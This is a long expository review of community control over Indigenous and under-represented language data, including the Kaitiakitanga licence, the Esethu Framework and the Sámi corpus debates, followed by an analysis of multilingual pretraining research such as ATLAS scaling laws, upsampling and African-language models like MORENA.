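Many researchers also follow an older set of principles called FAIR, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable so that others can check and build on published work. FAIR data need not be open to everyone, because "accessible" can mean access with permission. Community control conflicts more with open release. A community that puts recordings online under a permissive licence gives up most of its authority over them, because it cannot refuse later users. If it approves each user separately, it keeps its authority,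 but researchers have to wait and may be refused.

Trosterud, Wiechetek and Kappfjell, who work on Sámi language technology in Norway, give priority to the CARE principles in *Indigenous rights in, over or to research?* (2025). They argue that researchers should not share data when sharing it damages a language community.

### Te Hiku Media and the Kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media began in 1990 as a radio station in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand, and belongs to five iwi, or tribes. Its archive holds thousands of hours of audio, including interviews with elders who speak the local form of te reo. In 2013 elders and other native speakers met and passed two resolutions that led the station into digital work. Staff later began transcribing interviews by hand, found it too slow, and decided to build a speech recogniser.

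Te Hiku Media first went to the elders, explained the project's purpose and asked them to read phrases aloud. It needed many more voices, so it ran a public campaign. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases, which gave more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the resulting speech recogniser is 92% accurate for te reo Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes te reo and English.

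The recordings and tools come under a Kaitiakitanga licence. *Kaitiakitanga* means guardianship, and Te Hiku Media describes itself as the data's guardian, not its owner. It does not release its Māori data openly. Anyone who wants to use the data or tools has to ask Te Hiku Media, which decides according to *tikanga* (Māori customs and practices).

Te Hiku Media's terms vary by product. Under the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription service, people keep guardianship of the recordings they upload, but nobody may use the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this ban, a company could run Māori radio through the service and train its own speech recogniser on the transcripts. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the software that other programs connect to, extends guardianship to the models trained on the data.

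Rongo, a pronunciation app, processes recordings on the learner's phone. If the learner chooses to share them, Te Hiku Media becomes the guardian of the recordings and the app's scores, and may use them to improve its models.

The licence leaves a lot to judgment. Te Hiku Media calls it a living licence that will change. A company therefore cannot be sure what it will be allowed to do, and a speaker has to trust people who may run the organisation decades from now. Te Hiku Media attributes its success in gathering data to the trust it has built with Māori communities, and most of that work predates the licence.

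Any benefit from the data is supposed to go back to its source and into work on the language. Much of the funding so far has been public. Te Hiku Media won a Māori language grant in 2018 and a government data science grant in 2019, when it was the only community-led and Māori-led project to get one. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) adds that money from a Māori claim to rights in the 4G radio spectrum paid for speech recognition research. It is unclear how much, if anything, individual speakers received.

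Te Hiku Media has turned down companies that offered to buy its recordings, according to Azin and colleagues. No court appears to have ruled on its licence, however. Any licence is also limited because companies can collect audio without asking anyone for a copy, as OpenAI did when it scraped the web for Whisper. It is not known whether OpenAI scraped any of Te Hiku Media's recordings.

Other groups have taken up the idea. A New Zealand government lab made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku Media's permission, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab*. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice built by a university team under the researcher Te Taka Keegan, with an unrestricted award from Google. Keegan is discussing guardianship of the model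 with the three iwi of the woman whose voice it uses, instead of releasing it. A local company has donated a year of hosting and computing power. After that the guardians will need to find the money themselves, a cost that open release would have passed on to others.

### The Esethu Framework

Kaitiakitanga licences require someone to judge each request. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) tried to write fixed rules instead in *The Esethu Framework*. Their licence covers a dataset of isiXhosa, a South African language with about 8 million native speakers. Anyone may use the data for research under a standard non-commercial licence if they credit it and share adaptations on the same terms. Commercial users must apply for a separate licence and pay a fee, but African companies are exempt from the fee.

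The team defined an African company as one that is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or one based elsewhere whose largest shareholding is African. This rule is easy to apply but only loosely matches its aim. A Moroccan advertising firm with no isiXhosa speakers would pay nothing, while an isiXhosa speaker who started a company in London would have to pay if a British investor held the largest share.

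Under the commercial agreement, one party receives all the proceeds and must spend them on new datasets in isiXhosa or, if both parties agree, another African language. Speakers therefore gain through paid recording work rather than royalties. Rajab and colleagues say they paid the original speakers a fair rate but do not give the amount.

They also write that ownership stays with the native-speaking community. The published terms neither give isiXhosa speakers a vote nor name a body that represents them, and commercial users apply to the data partner. Even if a company and its partner ran the scheme fairly on speakers' behalf, this would be a weaker form of community control than Te Hiku Media's ties to five iwi provide.

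The dataset is small, with ten hours of recordings of eight people reading aloud from a government magazine. It contains a lot of information about how isiXhosa sounds but very little of what its speakers know. Training on it reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, measured on 40 minutes of speech from two people. This is a reasonable check of the recordings, but it doesn't test the licence. Rajab and colleagues report no sales, income or disputes.

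Their projection of the scheme's growth is hard to believe. They expect the dataset to reach 893 hours within a year, assuming monthly fees that start at 1% of the cost of the first ten hours and rise by 20% each quarter. At the original cost per hour, a year of those fees would pay for only about 1.6 more hours.

The licence may still be useful if it leads to the release of data that would otherwise be withheld. Rajab and colleagues mention an earlier project in Namibia that produced more than 5,000 Oshindonga sentences with English translations. The team could not release them because no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who had written them. But enforcement would be difficult, because a company could download the free research copy and train a commercial model on it, and outsiders would probably not find out.

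### The debate over Sámi corpora

The Sámi live in the north of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia and speak several related languages. Trosterud and colleagues belong to a group at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, that has spent two decades building spelling checkers, dictionaries and other tools. About half of the group is Indigenous, and 85% speak a Sámi language. It publishes all its data openly unless copyright or privacy prevents it, and users pay nothing. *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning*, by Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues, reports that translators, teachers and software companies have used the tools widely.

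The group favors openness for practical reasons. Sámi languages have little text and few people who can produce more, so every closed dataset means that someone has to repeat work. Trosterud and colleagues are especially concerned about the last fluent speakers, who may have limited working hours left. They would rather have those speakers tell stories, which record both the language and traditional life, than answer questions that interest only theoretical linguists. They also consider closed teaching materials for commercial companies bad practice.

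On AI, they argue that big technology companies have already taken the published texts, and that people should now concentrate on preventing harm and using whatever opportunities arise. This argument is good for texts already online but weak as a reason to publish anything new. Sámi AI Lab, which develops health and language services, goes further and wants Sámi data and expertise built into the core models.

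Norway's government has asked the National Library to develop language models in the two written forms of Norwegian and in Sámi languages. On 10 August 2026 the library launched models trained on copyrighted newspaper text, and the state funded compensation for the newspapers, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*. The announcement described these models as covering only the two forms of Norwegian.

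Kopinor, which represents copyright holders, says in *Trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026) that Norwegian language models should protect the economic and non-economic interests of Norwegian rights holders. But copyright would not necessarily protect a Sámi community. If a newspaper prints a herder's explanation of snow conditions, the newspaper can be paid for the article, but the herder and the people who passed on the knowledge would probably get nothing.

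### The case for withholding data

Te Hiku Media's central argument is that open data, though formally available to everyone, most benefits organisations that already have the computers, money and training to use it, which most Indigenous people lack. Trosterud and colleagues add that many communities expect little good from the next group of outsiders because so little came from the last, a view in which taking stories is like taking minerals.

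Withholding recordings is also easier to reverse than releasing them, because a community can release them later but cannot recall them after a company has trained on them. This favours waiting to release recordings whenever the consequences are hard to foresee. The recording itself should not be delayed for this reason, since fluent speakers may die in the meantime.

The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), an organisation in British Columbia, questions how much communities would gain from taking part. It says developers may demonstrate AI in English without explaining that almost none of these tools currently offer the same quality in any Indigenous language. The council argues that this exaggerated promise then draws money and attention away from community work that keeps a language in use. The concern is plausible, but the council does not estimate how much money has been diverted.

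The main argument against withholding data is that models will describe a community whether or not it contributes. If its members hold back their own accounts, models will rely on what anthropologists, missionaries and tourists have written. Speakers may also be left with tools that barely work, as Setswana speakers were with Whisper before Marivate and colleagues trained it on South African recordings.

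Te Hiku Media accepts part of this reply. In its article, it warns that people who hide knowledge from outsiders may also keep it from their own members, which stops it passing to the next generation, and it says that data should not be kept like a museum relic. About 84% of the members of its five iwi live outside the far north, so many can hear local speakers only if someone puts the recordings online.

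Much of the disagreement depends on whether a community can build good tools itself. Te Hiku Media built its own speech recogniser, so its speakers did not have to give up control of their recordings to get one. A community with 500 speakers and no radio archive may have to. The type of data also matters. Recordings of thousands of people reading ordinary phrases can improve a recogniser without revealing anything sensitive, while an hour-long recording of a healer adds little to its accuracy and may contain the knowledge the community wants to protect.

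### Who may speak for a community

Trosterud and colleagues point out that CARE gives authority to Indigenous peoples but leaves open who exercises it when their members disagree. They report that some Sámi want to share all language data, some only part of it and some none. People also disagree about whether AI will rescue their language community, destroy it or make no difference.

Te Hiku Media has Māori critics. Taiuru, in *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, argues that no person or iwi owns te reo Māori and that people should use it everywhere. When Te Hiku Media accused the translation company Lionbridge of digital colonisation, Taiuru replied that the broadcaster had a conflict of interest because it was competing for the same work. Taiuru does not advocate open data either, and in the same essay calls all computer recognition of te reo a form of colonisation, even when Māori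 do it. The essay also retells the story of Māui, who trapped his aunt's voice in a gourd and used it to call her wind without her consent. Elsewhere, Taiuru proposed five new licences based on Te Hiku Media's.

Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law treats te reo as a *taonga*, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. This supports a collective claim to the language but doesn't give any one organisation the right to exercise it. Narrower claims are easier to defend. Five iwi can reasonably decide about recordings of their own elders, and the plan to place the Waikato voice with the speaker's three iwi follows the same logic, but neither decision settles who may use the language as a whole.

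Communities can also exercise control through elected bodies. The Sámi Parliament in Norway represents Sámi voters, and its governing coalition's programme, NSR's *Mánočalbmi-erklæringen* (2025), has a chapter on artificial intelligence. But a majority can outvote the people most affected. Trosterud and colleagues give the example of a nursery that immerses children in South Sámi, a very small language. Opening it to North and Lule Sámi children would give more children a place to meet, but it would defeat the purpose of reviving South Sámi. They think researchers should explain the consequences of each choice and leave the decision to the people concerned.

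Many language communities have no representative body, and some have no agreed boundary. Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues (2024) note in *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* that a colonial border divides Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger. A developer who asks only a Nigerian institution for permission has not consulted the speakers in Niger.

When families disagree about sharing material, it also tends to be released. If ninety-nine families keep a story private and one posts it online, a crawler can collect it. But if every family had a veto, one refusal could prevent the rest from sharing anything. A rule that covers only the material a family recorded or inherited avoids some of these disputes, but it cannot resolve disputes over a story that all hundred families know.

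### Training compared with a store the community controls

With retrieval, a community can keep its knowledge on its own server instead of in a model's weights. A community can also train its own model and keep the weights, as Te Hiku Media does. The table compares these two approaches with a third, in which an outside company trains a model and releases it.

| | Outside company trains and releases a model | Community trains and hosts its own model | Community keeps documents for retrieval |
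|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a text | Only the company can retrain, and old copies stay in use | The community can retrain, at its own cost | Delete the document |
| Correct an error | Further training, with uncertain results | Further training, with uncertain results | Edit the document |
| Credit a source | Unreliable, because weights do not record where a fact came from | Unreliable, for the same reason | Attach a name to each document |
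| Limit who sees it | Very difficult | Control who can use the model | Set permission for each document |
| Fluency in the language | Possible with enough text or speech | Possible with enough text or speech | Little or none |

Azin and colleagues did preparatory work for a store of this kind with Inuit partners in the Canadian Arctic. The partners wanted proper credit for language and knowledge, for example by naming an elder who had coined a term in Inuinnaqtun, an endangered dialect. Together they chose nine subject areas, including food, health and governance. They then used software to search 417 public documents, about 31,000 pages, for passages and terms related to those areas.

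Three researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities checked 105 of the passages. They judged that 78% would be useful to a community but that the software had put only 65% in the right category. Azin and colleagues plan to have community members check the material directly, and later to build AI tools that defer to approved sources and credit them. They have not yet built or tested any. They searched only published research to avoid exposing sacred or unrecorded knowledge, so the store would begin with what academics chose to publish.

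Deleting a document from a retrieval store does not delete every trace of it. Users may have saved earlier answers. If an outside company runs the model, each retrieved passage goes through its computers, so the community needs a contract that forbids the company from keeping the text or training on it. If the document describes a remedy, the model may also have learned that remedy from an old botanical paper and may continue to describe it after the community has removed its own account.

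Retrieval does little to improve a model's fluency. A model that processes isiXhosa poorly will misinterpret an isiXhosa document, and a search system that doesn't support the language may never find it. Wright and colleagues found that retrieval made models' answers more varied, but they used ordinary web pages and English questions. A community could release everyday speech for training and keep restricted knowledge in the retrieval store. Someone would still have to listen to the everyday recordings before their release, because an elder who is asked about the weather may well explain how to find a medicinal plant.

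### Missing evidence on outcomes

Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser shows that an organisation can keep its data closed and still build a working tool, but one case can't show how often others would succeed. Te Hiku Media had an archive, public grants and a language with legal status, which other groups may lack. Groups that tried something similar and gave up are unlikely to have published a report.

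Enforcement has hardly been studied. The clearest attempt is by the Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada, whose managers prohibit unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from the project. Azin and colleagues, who mention the case, do not say whether the repositories complied.

Organisations with such licences could publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse and how much money goes back to speakers. Researchers could run Whisper and Te Hiku Media's recogniser on the same new recordings to see whether speakers lose or gain accuracy by using the community's tool. Measuring the effect on the language would take longer, because researchers would have to follow communities that released their data and similar ones that did not, and count how many children in each grow up speaking the community's language.

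## Pretraining experiments that add languages

Once developers have text in an under-represented language and permission to use it, they must decide how often to show it to the model. Upsampling gives a small corpus a larger share of the training data, but the model learns less from each repetition, and the repeated text displaces text in other languages. Each added language also competes for the model's capacity, because all the languages share the same weights.

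### Repeating a small corpus

Suppose a corpus has 99 units of text in one language and 1 unit in another, and the developer has enough compute to train on 100 units. Sampling in proportion to size gives the smaller language 1% of training, and the model trains on that language's text once.

Developers usually increase this share with temperature sampling, which raises each language's size to a power between 0 and 1 before calculating the shares. With a power of 0.3, a size of 99 becomes 3.97 and a size of 1 stays at 1, so the smaller language gets 1/4.97 of training, or about 20%. The model then trains on the small corpus about 20 times, but on only about 80 of the larger language's 99 units.

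Reading a page 20 times does not teach a model as much as reading 20 different pages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimate the difference with a repetition function. If a corpus contains *U* units of text and the model reads it *n* times, with *n* greater than 1, the repeated text is worth

*S* = *U* × [1 + (1 − exp(−λ(*n* − 1))) / λ]

units of fresh text. The number λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. Longpre and colleagues do not report the values they fitted, so the table uses two invented ones.

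| Power | Smaller language's share | Times its text is read | Worth in fresh units, λ = 1.0 | Worth in fresh units, λ = 0.1 | Units of the larger language read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 99 |
| 0.7 | 4% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 80 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 2.0 | 10.9 | 50 |

If λ is 1.0, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few passes, and a power of 0.3 wastes most of the smaller language's share. If λ is 0.1, 20 passes give far more benefit than four. Even then, when the power of 0.3 is replaced with equal shares, the larger language loses 30 units and the smaller one gains only 1.4.

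Because the function levels off but never falls, it can't describe overfitting, where a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Temperature sampling can repeat text in very small languages an absurd number of times. In the AfirkaLLM collection described earlier, Kiswahili has about 3.5 billion tokens, and the 173 smallest languages have about 108,000 each on average. With a power of 0.3, a model would read a language of that size more than 1,400 times for every pass through the Kiswahili text. The UniMax sampling method avoids this by making the shares as even as possible while limiting how often any text repeats. Princeton's *Lugha-Llama*, a blog post about a model for African languages, describes using UniMax with a limit of four passes because earlier research had found no discernible harm from repeating text that many times. In the function, four passes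 count as 3.6 if λ is 0.1 but only 1.95 if λ is 1.0, so the finding of no discernible harm fits 0.1 better.

The AfirkaLLM team plans to balance its 40 focus languages using a "temper lever". Data Science for Social Impact's October 2026 post describes the data for this experiment but gives no training results, so it is unclear how much the lever helps the smaller languages or harms Afrikaans and Kiswahili.

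### The ATLAS formula

ATLAS stands for Adaptive Transfer Scaling Law. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from the model's size and the amount of training text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, with the minus sign removed, averaged over the test text. A token the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the total, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Longpre and colleagues adjusted the loss so that differences in how software splits each language into tokens would not distort comparisons.

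Researchers ran 774 training experiments on MADLAD-400, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Most runs used one language, two languages or a mixture of up to 50. Only a few base models were trained on more than 400 languages, using a UniMax mixture of the whole corpus. English made up 5% of that mixture, Swahili 0.72% and Yoruba 0.06%. The researchers measured loss in 48 languages, so they did not test most of the languages in the mixture.

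The formula for loss is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the effective amount of text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Longpre and colleagues estimated *A*, *B*, α and β from the experiments. Effective text is a sum:

*D* = *S*(target language) + Σ τᵢ *S*(language *i*) + τ₀ *S*(all other languages)

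The first term is the text in the language being tested (the target), after the repetition function has discounted repeats. The middle terms cover up to three individual languages, each with its own weight τ, which measures how much a unit of text in that language contributes to the target. The last term covers everything else.

In the two-language example with a power of 0.3, the small corpus is worth 9.5 units if λ is 0.1. The model is also trained on 80 units of the larger language. If each of those were worth a tenth of a unit to the smaller language, they would add 8 units, for a total of 17.5. Text in a large language can therefore help a model predict a small one almost as much as the small language's own text does. But the larger language's text cannot include a remedy that only the smaller language's speakers know.

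Longpre and colleagues tested the formula, ATLAS, on runs they had left out when fitting it. They report R², where 1 is perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and negative values are worse. For the largest multilingual models, ATLAS scored 0.89. The standard scaling law, Chinchilla, scored −0.99 when given only the amount of text in the target language. For language mixtures not used in fitting, ATLAS scored 0.82, and 0.66 without separate weights for particular languages. Which other languages are included therefore matters, as well as how much text there is in them.

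These scores are averages over eight languages at most, and Swahili is the only African one. Longpre and colleagues also trained models on Yoruba alone but give no fitted formula for it. Oddly, *E* is zero in the Swahili formula, which would mean that a large enough model with enough text could predict every Swahili sentence perfectly. When they trained on one language at a time, β ranged from 0.26 for Swahili to 0.64 for French, although they describe the curves for different languages as nearly parallel. At those values, halving the part of the loss that depends on text would take about 14 times as much effective text in Swahili and three times as much in French. MADLAD-400 has only 770 million unique tokens of Swahili, probably too few to estimate these numbers well, so the formula is a shaky basis for planning a much larger Swahili model.

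### Which languages help each other

To measure transfer between two languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens. They trained another on an equal mixture of the target and a partner language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is

2 − (tokens for the bilingual model) / (tokens for the single-language model)

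If the partner language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and the score is 0. If the model needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5.

The results form a matrix of 38 by 38 languages. Pairs that share a script, such as the Latin alphabet, averaged a score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that a shared script helps because the two languages have many tokens in common. Sharing a language family also raised the score. Some related pairs helped each other, including Spanish and Portuguese, Swedish and Norwegian, and Indonesian and Malay.

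Both averages are negative, so a typical partner slowed learning even when it shared the script. If the scores follow the definition directly, −0.23 means the bilingual model needed about 12% more text in the target language than a model trained on that language alone, and −0.39 means about 20% more. English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart, French for 16 and Spanish for 13, but even a top-five partner may have slowed learning, only less than other partners did. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language considered.

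However, the team measured only about 80 of the 1,444 scores directly, all between ten widely used languages, of which Hindi and Vietnamese were probably the nearest to under-represented. It estimated the rest with a second experiment that needed less compute. The team took a base model trained on the full multilingual mixture, trained it further on one language, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. A statistical model then predicted the transfer scores from these changes. Its predictions were accurate for the directly measured pairs (R² of 0.85), but those tests could not establish whether it also works for Pashto. It ranked Hebrew among the five best partners for 11 of the 30 languages, although few of them share Hebrew's script or family, which may be an error.

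The scores also apply to training with more text than any small language has. To train on 42 billion tokens of Swahili, a developer would have to repeat all the Swahili in MADLAD-400 about 55 times. When a language has so little text, developers must often choose between adding a partner language and repeating the same text again, and a partner with a slightly negative score could still be the better option.

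Training on one language may help a model with a second language even if the reverse is not true. Across all pairs, the scores for the two directions had a correlation of −0.11, although they tended to match when the languages shared both script and family. Larger models showed less interference between languages. A developer could use the matrix to choose which partner languages to try for a Gujarati model, but should confirm the choice with a small training run.

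### The curse of multilinguality

Researchers call the loss of performance from adding languages to a model of fixed size the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, giving every language in a mixture an equal share. They fitted this formula:

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β

*K* is the number of languages and *D* is now the amount of text in each one. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training text were. The estimates for φ and ψ were 0.11 and −0.04. Going from 10 languages to 40 in a model of the same size raises the middle term by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 16%, because more languages share the same weights. It lowers the last term by about 5% if each language keeps the same amount of text, because training on one language helps the model a little with the others.

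The researchers used these numbers to derive how much a developer must add to keep the original languages at the same loss. For *r* times as many languages, the best plan is to multiply the model's size by *r*^(φ/α) and the total text by *r*^(1 + ψ/β). For four times as many languages, these factors are 1.4 and 2.74. A developer with a model of 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens in 10 languages, could serve 40 languages with 1.4 billion parameters and 274 billion tokens. Text per language would fall from 10 billion tokens to 6.85 billion. Training would take about 3.8 times as much computation, because computation grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens.

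By this estimate, the cost per language hardly changes as a model covers more languages. A company that can pay for a somewhat larger model therefore can't reasonably argue that adding an excluded language would ruin the model's performance in the others.

But the rule depends on having enough text. Swahili's 770 million tokens are about a ninth of the 6.85 billion in the example, and this part of the study did not account for repetition. The mixtures with up to 32 languages contained only widely written ones, such as German, Japanese and Ukrainian, while Bambara, Ewe, Guaraní and Oromo appeared only in the mixture of 50. This makes it hard to separate the effect of adding more languages from the effect of adding less widely written ones. The study also did not test adding a hundredth or thousandth language.

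### Adapting a model or starting again

A team that wants a model for one language can train it from scratch or continue pretraining an existing multilingual model on that language. The existing model has a head start because it has already learned a lot about text in general. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages, with models of 2 billion parameters. The adapted model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. They don't explain why the adapted model eventually falls behind.

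They also estimated the computation a new model needs to overtake an adapted one as a constant multiplied by *N*^1.65, where *N* is the number of parameters. The constant is 10,283,128 on a chart and 1,113,708 in the text, but only the smaller one fits their other results. With it, a new model would overtake an adapted one after about 206 billion tokens at 2 billion parameters and about 500 billion tokens at 8 billion parameters. With the larger constant, the 2-billion-parameter model would need 1.9 trillion tokens.

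Few under-represented languages have close to this much text. A developer would have to repeat MADLAD-400's Swahili text 187 times to reach 144 billion tokens. For one such language, adapting an existing model is almost certainly the better use of a small budget, at least if the aim is lower loss. A team that trains on several languages together could have enough text to train a model from scratch.

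Training a new model from scratch also lets developers make a tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, for that model's languages. An adapted model normally keeps the original's tokeniser, and one built mainly from English text may split an isiZulu word into many small pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

### Models built for African languages

*Lugha-Llama* (2025) describes a model of the same name, adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by further training on 10 billion tokens. The original model was trained mostly on English. About 60% of the added data came from a collection of African-language text and 40% was in English, to preserve what the model had already learned. Results were best when the English portion consisted of educational pages. An author's post, also titled *Lugha-Llama*, reports gains of up to 8 points on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions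 translated into African languages, with the largest gain in Igbo.

A model can learn something from an English page and use it to answer a question in Igbo, which is encouraging. But the added educational text was in English and the questions were translated from an English exam, so the gain is not evidence that the model learned more of what Igbo speakers know.

Adapting a model to more languages sometimes improves its task scores only slightly. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports scores for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on school mathematics problems in ten African languages. The average rose from 2.9% to 4.7% after further training on African languages, but these averages match the individual scores only if Amharic, which fell from 10% to 8%, is left out. With all ten languages, the average rose from 3.6% to 5.0%. When the prompt included eight solved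 examples, scores improved in every language, and the average rose from 6.4% to 9.6%.

These results compare the same model before and after training. Comparing models from different developers is less reliable. Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* tested eight small models, some of them adapted to African languages, on 2,569 Swahili education questions. It warns against attributing the differences in results to the adaptation, because some of the adapted models needed differently worded prompts.

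In 2026, the South African company Vambo AI released MORENA, a model trained from scratch. *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that it has 1.5 billion parameters and covers English, French and 12 African languages, including Hausa, Kinyarwanda and Nigerian Pidgin. It beat larger models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on a language benchmark, according to Udinmwen's *A homegrown African AI model is beating bigger rivals* (2026).

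The benchmark measures bits per byte, a form of loss that allows fair comparison between models with different tokenisers. A computer stores each basic Latin letter as one byte, or eight bits. The score is the number of bits needed to store each byte of the original text if a program compressed it using the model's predictions, so lower is better. According to the Taiwanese news report *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益* (葉, 2026), MORENA scored 1.408, ahead of 25 other models. At that rate, a text would shrink to about 18% of its original size.

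Some of MORENA's advantage comes from its tokeniser, since Gemma 3 needs 1.39 times as many tokens for the same African text. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model is also eight times as large as MORENA, so it needs about 11 times as much computation to process a page, yet it predicts the text less well. In eight of its 12 languages, MORENA also did better than Lugha-Llama, which has five times as many parameters. However, the comparison would favour MORENA if the test text came from the same collections as its training text.

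Training took about 22,000 hours on A100 chips and cost an estimated $40,000, less than the estimated total pay of the speakers in the Kenyan recording project. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed and the main model used all those hours, MORENA could have processed about 1.1 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times AfirkaLLM's whole collection. A run of that length would therefore have repeated its African text many times or included a lot of English and French.

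Isheanesu Misi, a co-founder of Vambo AI, told reporters that MORENA is the largest open African model trained from scratch and more than three times the size of the next. That is doubtful, because *Aura-1B*, trained from scratch for 21 African languages on a temperature-balanced mixture, has 1.0 billion parameters, and WakandaAI's *Aura 2B* has 1.8 billion. The claim could have been correct at the time if both models came out later.

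A list of supported languages shows little about how much text a model had in each. MORENA covers both Afrikaans and isiNdebele, but there is far more open text in Afrikaans. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a corpus and a small model for South African languages. Afrikaans had 2.48 billion training tokens, or 65% of the total, while isiNdebele had 818,549, or 0.02%, about eight books' worth. The team averaged its test losses across languages so that good results in Afrikaans would not hide bad ones in isiNdebele. An overall score for MORENA should be averaged across languages for the same reason.

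### Lower loss and speakers' knowledge

Most of these experiments measure loss, and a model can lower its loss in a language without learning much of what the speakers know. Most tokens in a text are common words, word endings and punctuation, and a model that learns isiZulu grammar will predict these better. Rare facts take up very few tokens, so learning them lowers the loss very little.

For most languages, Longpre and colleagues measured test loss on about 20 million tokens. Suppose that this text describes 100 local plant remedies and that the important part of each description is 10 tokens long. If training raised the probability the model gave each of these 1,000 tokens from 1% to 90%, the average loss would fall by only about 0.0002. That change would be too small to distinguish from noise, so the average loss would not show whether the model had learned all 100 remedies or none.

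The other test set, FLORES-101, contains the same sentences translated into each of its languages, so it is good for comparing languages. But it includes no knowledge found in only one of them.

Loss may also be a poor guide to how many times to repeat a text. The repetition function discounts later passes because rereading a page does little to help a model predict new pages. But when a healer's account appears on only one page, the aim is for the model to remember that page. The twentieth pass might barely lower loss and still fix the plant's name in the model's weights. A developer who stopped at four passes because loss had levelled off could lose facts that more repetition would have kept. But too many passes might teach a model to recite the page without being able to answer a question about it.

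A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could pick a few hundred facts that each appear on only one page of a small corpus, train copies of a model with 1, 4 and 20 passes over that corpus, and ask about the facts in new wording, both in the small language and in English. For languages that already have a good set of cultural questions, they would not need to write new ones. MORENA covers Igbo, so its developers could train a version to answer questions, run it on the 296-question test by Uzor and colleagues, and have Igbo speakers mark its explanations.

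## Studies of translated and machine-generated training text

Upsampling can only repeat what speakers of a language have already written. Developers can also generate new text with machines, and for some languages there is now far more of this text than speakers have put online. How much a model can learn about a community from such text depends on where the facts in it came from.

### Sources of the facts in generated text

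Developers often translate English documents to produce training text in other languages. A Maltese translation of an English page about a tree contains only what the English writer knew. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. The translated text contains 182 times as much Maltese and 153 times as much Irish as HPLT 3.0, a large collection of ordinary web pages.

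A developer can instead give a language model a document in the local language and have it write a lesson, or questions and answers, based on it. The facts come partly from the document and partly from the model's memory. *BhashaKritika* (2025), which describes synthetic pretraining text for Indian languages, includes a prompt with an extract from a web page and instructions to write a detailed unit of a university textbook related to it, with examples such as important dates in history. The model must also avoid phrases like "as per the extract", so a reader of the finished unit can't tell which dates were on the original page.

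A model can also generate training text using only what it has already learned. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to generate 5,007 examples about culture, checked them for agreement across languages, and trained the same model on them along with 1,668 examples from the Aya Dataset. This could help a model give an answer in Hausa that it previously gave only in English. But a fact the model had learned in only one language would probably fail the agreement check, and a remedy known to a single people is likely to be such a fact.

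Finally, speakers can correct a machine's draft. The facts still come from the draft, apart from any that the speakers add.

### Translated web pages in pretraining

Idahl and colleagues trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They trained one on HPLT 2.0, an earlier version of the web collection, and others on the translations. They then averaged benchmark scores over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. A model trained on translations reached the HPLT model's final score with 72% fewer tokens, and its own final score was about 15% higher.

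This doesn't show that translated text is better than native text. The English pages were those a quality classifier had rated highest, while the HPLT pages had not passed an equally strict filter. Idahl and colleagues accept that this difference could explain the whole gain. Many of the benchmarks are also translated from English, which gives an advantage to models that have learned what English pages discuss.

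The benchmark scores also don't reflect differences in translation quality. In Swedish, models trained on the output of three translation systems scored almost the same, although human raters had clearly preferred one family of systems. The evidence on the trained models' fluency is mixed. DeepSeek V3.1, a language model used as a judge, rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as those trained on native text. Human raters preferred the model trained on native text more often in five of six languages, but they made only 482 judgments, half of them in Swedish.

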